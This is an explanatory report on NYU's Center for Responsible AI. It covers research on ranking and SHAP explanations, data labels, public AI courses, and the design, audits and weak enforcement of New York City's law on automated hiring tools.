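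The explanation for a score can differ from the explanation for the resulting rank. Texas A&M was 34th of 189 departments in CSRankings, about 61 places above the middle. ShaRP attributes roughly 21 of those places to its publications on computer systems, 20 to AI, 19 to interdisciplinary work and 2 to theory. For the department's score, interdisciplinary work contributes the most, systems is third, and theory's contribution is negative.

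The score and rank explanations differ for two main reasons. A higher score improves a department's rank only if the department overtakes another, so the same extra point can move it up many places where scores are close together and none where they are far apart. The two explanations also start from different points. A few very high scores pull up the average, leaving over 70% of departments below it, so a feature can look like a weakness in the score explanation and a strength in the rank explanation.

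Pliatsika and colleagues conclude that Texas A&M should concentrate on systems if it wants to rise in the ranking, but this does not quite follow. The 21 places measure how much the department's present record in systems helps it compared with other departments' records, and its next few papers might raise its rank more if they were in another field. The same distinction matters to a rejected applicant, who cares more about what would change her place than about what explains it.

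The method looks more useful for auditing. The researchers trained two ranking models for the moving company example, in which lifting ability is supposed to matter, and tested them on separate sets of 2,000 records. One model did not appear to use sex, but race raised some applicants by roughly 400 places. The other relied heavily on both, and lifting ability hardly counted in parts of the ranking. The researchers also tried that example's correction, which treats all applicants as members of one group. It reduced the influence of race and sex somewhat, but they judged it effective only for the top tenth of the ranking. The group deserves credit for publishing this, since Stoyanovich had helped develop the correction.

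They also compared ShaRP with other methods. On the departments data, ShaRP was the best at giving similar explanations to departments with similar features and ranks, while SHAP often gave nearly the same explanation to departments that were far apart in the ranking. ShaRP can be slow, however, because the number of feature combinations roughly doubles with each added feature. With ten features and about 3,500 people, an exact explanation of one person's rank took almost 33 minutes. A version that sampled 20 other people took about nine seconds once the software had stored some earlier results.

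There is less evidence that people understand the explanations. In a test with 13 academics, the seven who saw explanations of rank answered 73% of 22 questions correctly, while the six who saw explanations of score answered 67% correctly, an average difference of between one and two questions per person. The researchers call this result preliminary, and none of the participants was a job applicant trying to understand a rejection.

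### When the explanation changes and the decision does not

An explanation is not much use to an applicant or an auditor if someone else could get a different one from the same software. Stoyanovich's group has found two ways this can happen with SHAP.

A SHAP explanation can depend on how the data describe a person. Analysts often replace exact ages with ranges, for example, and Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects explanations in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. Suppose a lender rejects Ann, who is 30, and few other applicants are so young. Her age looks important if SHAP uses exact ages, but seems to matter much less if it uses "below 50" and "50 and above", because Ann then looks typical. The lender's model and decision are the same in both cases.

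The researchers tested this on American census survey records from Virginia, with 46,144 people in an income dataset and 25,524 in one on public health insurance. For one person in the income data, sorting ages into 12 equal ranges cut the weight of age from 0.99 to 0.37, and age fell from the most important feature to the fifth. In the most extreme cases age moved by 20 places. (The dataset has only eight features, but the software treats each category of a feature such as race as a separate one.)

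The figure of 20 places probably overstates the problem, because it comes from tests in which the researchers retrained the model on the grouped ages. A model trained only on age ranges may really rely less on age. The results of the tests without retraining are more worrying. In the insurance data, putting White and Black people into one category brought the apparent importance of race close to zero, and 98% of the explanations still agreed with the model's predictions.

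A company could therefore hide its use of age or race by choosing a convenient grouping, without changing the model. An auditor who received only the model and the prepared data would be unlikely to notice. The researchers offer no technical defence but recommend that audits also cover how companies prepare their data. An auditor could start by asking for the original records.

Ordinary grouping may do less damage than these results suggest. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), a follow-up from November, compared SHAP with LIME, another popular explanation method. Grouping numbers into ranges materially changed the SHAP values for a large majority of people but hardly changed the order of the features. With LIME, rerunning the software changed the order more than grouping did. Someone who sees only a list of the main reasons might therefore notice little difference,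 unless the company chose the groups to mislead.

The other problem is that SHAP can explain the same decision differently each time it is run. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes Alice, whom a credit model rejects with high confidence. In one run, SHAP lists the main reasons as the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another, it lists her savings, her current account and her credit history. The model and Alice's data are unchanged, but SHAP has drawn a different random sample of other people to fill in the "missing" features.

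To find out how common this is, the researchers tested several types of model on four datasets covering credit, income and diabetes. They ran SHAP five times for each person, using samples of 100 people, a common size in SHAP's official tutorials, and compared every pair of runs. They counted the top three features as disagreeing only if the difference exceeded a benchmark based on randomly shuffled rankings. For one type of neural network, between 24% and 49% of pairs disagreed, depending on the dataset. The worst result was on a credit dataset of 45,000 people, where even the most important feature differed in 42.9% of pairs. On the two smallest datasets, the most important feature kept first place in about 96% of runs.

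A common check, the distance between the two sets of numbers, would have missed all this, because essentially no pairs exceeded the benchmark. Many features have almost equal weights, so a tiny change in the numbers can reorder the list that people read. Even high-confidence predictions did not always have stable explanations. Replacing the random sample with a compact summary of the data made the results consistent across runs, but on the large credit dataset the top three features usually differed from those that SHAP gave when it used all the training data.

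Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results vary. Alice might learn that her savings were among the top three reasons in four runs out of five. On the large credit dataset, one run for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person, so five runs for Alice would take less than a minute. An auditor checking thousands of decisions would need much longer, but a single run that leaves race out of the top three is weak evidence that race did not matter.

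Neither study tested ShaRP, which also depends on how the data describe people and uses random samples in its faster version. Its developers report a "fidelity" above 0.99 out of 1 for this version, but fidelity measures only how closely the contributions add up to the right outcome, and two explanations that give quite different reasons, like Alice's, can both score high.

### A label for recruiters

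Even with more reliable numbers, designers would still have to decide whom an explanation is for. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Sloane, Stoyanovich and colleagues proposed "contextual transparency". They argued that no system can be perfectly transparent to everyone, and that designers should start with a particular profession and how it works. Social scientists would study what people in that profession need to know, engineers would determine what information the system can provide, and information designers would present it in a usable form.

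They chose LinkedIn Recruiter, a search tool that gives recruiters a ranked list of possible candidates, and used a study of how recruiters use such systems to design a prototype nutritional label for the rankings. Basing the label on recruiters' use is sensible because they cannot change LinkedIn's formula but can change the search or read further down the list. But the prototype would depend on LinkedIn for much of its information, and a label for recruiters does little for a qualified person who never appears in their results.

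### Labels that machines can read

Stoyanovich's latest proposal is for labels that software can read as well. Each dataset would have a label giving its origin, release date, uncertainty and conditions of use. She presented the idea in February 2026 at United Nations headquarters, to senior officials from national statistical agencies and international data bodies. AI systems now summarize official statistics for users, often without citing the source. According to NYU Tandon, her example was a question about a country's GDP, which a system may answer confidently while mixing old and new releases, ignoring later revisions and leaving out the uncertainty. She argued that the need for labels will grow as AI agents act on such figures without a person checking them first.

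Much of this goes back to *Refining the Concept of a Nutritional Label for Data and Models*, a 2018 blog post by Stoyanovich and Howe. They wanted labels to be short, specific, comparable and useful for making a decision. They also wanted software to read the labels, combine them when datasets are merged, and carry them through each processing step. Combining labels is hard because a group can be well represented in each of two datasets but scarce among the records that appear in both. In their 2022 article, Stoyanovich and colleagues added that people still made many such labels by hand, usually for a single dataset or model, and that software should generate them as it processes the data.

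Statistical agencies could start labelling their own releases without anyone's permission. But they do not control the AI systems that copy their figures, and a label helps only if those systems keep it and show the relevant parts to the user. NYU Tandon's account of the talk names no agency or AI company that has agreed to use such labels.

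## What has the Center done in public education and policy, and with what result?

Labels and explanations are of little use to people who do not know what to look for in them, and few companies will publish them unless a law requires it. The Center therefore runs courses, and Stoyanovich advises lawmakers. It is easier to find out what the Center has taught and which committees she has addressed than whether anyone learned much or a law made hiring fairer.

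### A course for data scientists

NYU first offered a semester-long course in responsible data science in spring 2019, before the Center was founded, for graduate students and advanced undergraduates. Stoyanovich and Lewis (2019), in *Teaching Responsible Data Science*, explain that existing ethics courses relied on texts alone, so technical students often saw them as a distraction from the "real" material. In the new course, students write programs and then short essays on what the results mean. The only prerequisite is an introductory course in data science or computer science. The instructors did not require machine learning because they wanted to reach students early and attract people from other fields.

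The course has six modules: a week of introductory cases, then two weeks on the data life cycle, three on fairness and diversity, and two each on transparency, privacy, and law and professional ethics. The first week previews the "impossibility results", proofs that a system generally cannot satisfy several definitions of fairness at once. The instructors introduce them this early to dispel any belief that technology alone can solve the problem.

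In the first lab, students reproduce part of "Machine Bias", a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Later labs cover imputation, LIME, nutritional labels for rankings and synthetic data that protects privacy. For the project, pairs of students choose an automated decision system, typically one built for an online competition, and make a nutritional label for it. They must also say whether they would be comfortable seeing the system in use.

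The evidence that the course works is mostly student feedback. Students liked the content and the pace, and several asked for more on transparency. The instructors judged every team's project insightful, but they planned to assess students' prior knowledge only from the next run, so the first had no baseline for measuring learning. One student wrote that he had long tried to convince colleagues that choosing between a mean and a median for an insurance rate is an ethical decision, and that the course gave him the tools to argue it.

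Stoyanovich and Lewis also planned an undergraduate version for spring 2021, as a requirement of NYU's new data science major. They put the lectures and labs online for other universities to use.

### We Are AI

The Center's main course for the general public is We Are AI, which it launched on 19 May 2021 with Queens Public Library and Peer 2 Peer University. Peer 2 Peer University supports "learning circles", small groups that study a course together. According to NYU Tandon's *Innovative free course empowers citizens to advocate for ethical AI* (2021), Stoyanovich led We Are AI with Eric Corbett, one of the Center's early affiliates. The course is free, lasts five weeks, and requires no mathematics or programming. Ten-minute videos explain how a program learns from data, how to design a classifier, and how racial and gender bias can affect hiring and online advertising. A comic series accompanies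 the course, and the Center has since added comics in several languages and animated shorts.

The organisers wanted participants to help shape the laws on AI. They also meant to use the course to study which channels, media and curricula work best for teaching the public, and that research could have shown whether the course succeeded. In its 2026 profile of Stoyanovich, NYU Tandon calls the Center's educational tools "widely used" but gives no number of participants or measure of what they learned. Even a count of the learning circles would help indicate whether the course reached a few dozen library users or thousands.

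### Students in Ukraine and a forum in New York

The results of RAI for Ukraine are better documented. The Center founded the programme after Russia's 2022 invasion to train Ukrainian undergraduate and graduate students in responsible AI research. Students receive academic credit and a stipend, and work with researchers in the United States and Europe. By 2026 the programme had more than 70 mentors at 35 institutions in 12 countries, according to NYU Tandon.

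The programme produced *Still More Shades of Null*, the large study of imputation. It also produced a study in a Nature journal of how the war affected Ukrainian higher education. Some students therefore completed serious research while their country was at war. NYU Tandon reports the number of mentors but not of students, so it is unclear how typical the published students are or how many have stayed in research.

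The New York AI Exchange is more recent and has fewer results to show. In NYU Tandon's *Greedy Algorithms, Public Goods*, Stoyanovich describes it as a forum where people share experiences and influence how AI is taught and governed. She argues that even well-meaning experts have no right to decide on their own how these systems should operate. Her argument supports having a forum, but it is not yet clear whether this one has influenced any decision, because its public record consists mostly of descriptions like hers.

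### The hiring law

The Center's policy work is easiest to assess for Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools, because outsiders have studied the law closely. The law began in 2020 as a City Council bill, Int. 1894. Stoyanovich testified about the bill to the Council's technology committee on 12 November 2020 (*Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology*, 2020).

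Others thought the bill went too far or not far enough. On the day of the hearing, the Consumer Data Industry Association (2020) wrote to oppose it, arguing that hiring algorithms often reduce bias and that the bill ignored the unconscious bias of human recruiters. The argument is reasonable, since an audit of the software alone cannot show whether people would have chosen more fairly, but it is a stronger reason to audit human decisions too than to leave the software unaudited.

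Civil rights and labor groups had the opposite worry. In a letter that BetaNYC (2020), a civic technology group, published the day before the hearing, they warned that the bill could prove "counterproductive" against algorithmic discrimination. They wanted employers and vendors to be required to reduce any unequal impact they found and to consider less discriminatory alternatives. In April 2021 other groups went further. In *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020*, on the website of the anti-surveillance organisation S.T.O.P., they asked the Council to drop the audits and suspend all use of these tools.

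The New York City Council passed an amended bill on 10 November 2021, and the mayor returned it unsigned (New York City Council, *Local Law No. 144 of 2021*, 2021). The bill's original title concerned the sale of hiring tools, but the final law regulates the employers and employment agencies that use them. The law was due to take effect in January 2023, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set 5 July 2023 as the start of enforcement (DCWP, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*).

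It is hard to establish how much of the law is due to Stoyanovich. In comments on the draft rules, Stoyanovich (2023) wrote that she had "actively participated in the deliberations" before the law's adoption and had written extensively about its auditing and disclosure requirements. This is good evidence that she took part, but it is her own account and does not show that any clause came from her.

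The law matches some of her published views better than others. It gives candidates some information about what a tool assesses, but it does not include the requirement she and her colleagues had argued for, that employers show this is relevant to the work. This is a large omission, because a tool that scored applicants at random would favour no group and so would probably do very well in the audit.

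### What the audits measure

The law firm DLA Piper's guide *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the main duties. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year and must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also notify candidates in the city and tell them how to request an alternative process or an accommodation. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

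The main measure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 30% of men and 18% of women, the ratio for women is 0.18/0.30 = 0.6. American regulators have long used a "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact but does not prove that an employer broke the law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the 0.6 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant could still sue under other laws.

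Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 16 of them are men, 16% of the men and 4% of the women are selected, a ratio of 0.25, but the impact ratio in the audit would still be 1.

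In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 bias audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. The problems they found included metrics that do not reflect how employers use the tools. Some audits combined data in ways that readers could not follow or made questionable use of "test data" instead of records of real applicants. Many also lacked demographic information for applicants, and the researchers showed that counting those applicants could often put a tool below the four-fifths mark.

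Suppose, for example, that 400 men and 400 women state their sex, and a tool advances 120 of the men and 108 of the women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is a comfortable 0.9. Another 200 applicants leave the question blank, and the tool advances 10 of them. If all 200 were women, the true rate for women would be 118 out of 600, and the ratio would fall to about 0.66. That is the extreme case, but nobody reading the published figure could rule it out.

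The audits cover race, ethnicity and sex, but not age or disability. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes both this gap and the law's narrow definition of a hiring tool partly to industry lobbying.

### Who complied, and who checked

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (under 5%) and notices from 13. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

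These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because tracking software does not always count legally as a hiring tool. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including human judgement. An employer that gives a program's score, a test and an interview equal weight could reasonably conclude that the law does not apply. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, companies essentially decide for themselves whether it does. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for situations where nobody outside a company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

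Some people thought even this definition was too broad. One commenter on the draft rules in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) asked for "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" to be removed from it. By contrast, SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, quoted Hilke Schellmann, an NYU journalism professor who has written a book on hiring software, calling the law "absolutely toothless". The evidence so far better supports her view, since the law places little burden on employers if most of them can decide that they are exempt.

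The audits that do exist are hard to find. The city had no public collection of them, and Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. Someone deciding whether to apply for a job is unlikely to search that hard.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies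 and found at least 17 potential problems. Researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had already listed all 32 as publishing audits, so the DCWP's review missed employers that had published none.

The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Few test complaints reached the DCWP, so a shortage of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. The DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including those to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

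Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to the law firm's clients, reports that the DCWP has more money, more staff and a new data analysis division under Sam Levine, who became commissioner that year. The firm advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. However, much of the agency's recent activity concerns prices, subscriptions and customer service. Levine appeared alongside former AI researchers and workers' advocates at the City Council's first citywide hearing on AI, held in October. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws, and Local Law 144 would be an obvious place to start.

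The law has influenced the wider debate. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) still describes it as the first of its kind in the country and calls for more safeguards. It is unclear whether the law has helped applicants. The compliance studies count audits and notices, and neither they nor the Comptroller's findings show that any employer hired different people because of the law.

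### Congress and City Hall

Stoyanovich has also advised Congress, testifying on 8 April 2025 at a House hearing on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose AI models had matched American ones while using less advanced chips (House Science Committee Democrats, *DeepSeek*, 2025). *DeepSeek and the Future of AI* (2025), published by the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre where she is a partner investigator, summarises her three recommendations. She asked the government to fund open research, including data and computing power for universities and start-ups. She also wanted developers of federally funded AI to disclose how they build, train and test their models, with incentives for companies to do the same. Finally, she called for strong data protection, including limits on sending Americans' data to countries without safeguards.

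The first request got the press attention. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted Stoyanovich saying that the country "simply cannot compete against China" without a resource like the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that gives researchers access to computing and data. A bill to make the scheme permanent had failed in the previous Congress, and the subcommittee's chairman reintroduced it, according to NYU Tandon's *NAIRR ‘Essential’ to maintain US leadership in AI, experts say*. She was therefore supporting an existing proposal, as were other witnesses. As a researcher with federal grants, she also had an interest in the outcome, though that does not make her argument wrong.

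She has been blunter about her own city. She said of its plans for an AI Action Plan and a new office for algorithms, "it really pains me to see that we're not very far along". In NYU Tandon's *The US has failed to pass AI regulation*, she adds that five or six years after the city started, it had still not set out principles for governing its own use of AI. This criticism is much closer to her complaints on the Task Force in 2019 than to NYU's later praise of that group.

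Outside reviewers have since found similar problems. City & State (2026) reported in August that a State Comptroller's review had criticised the city for, among other things, relying on agencies to report their own AI tools. A city spokesman replied that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more fully, or only that they are using more AI.
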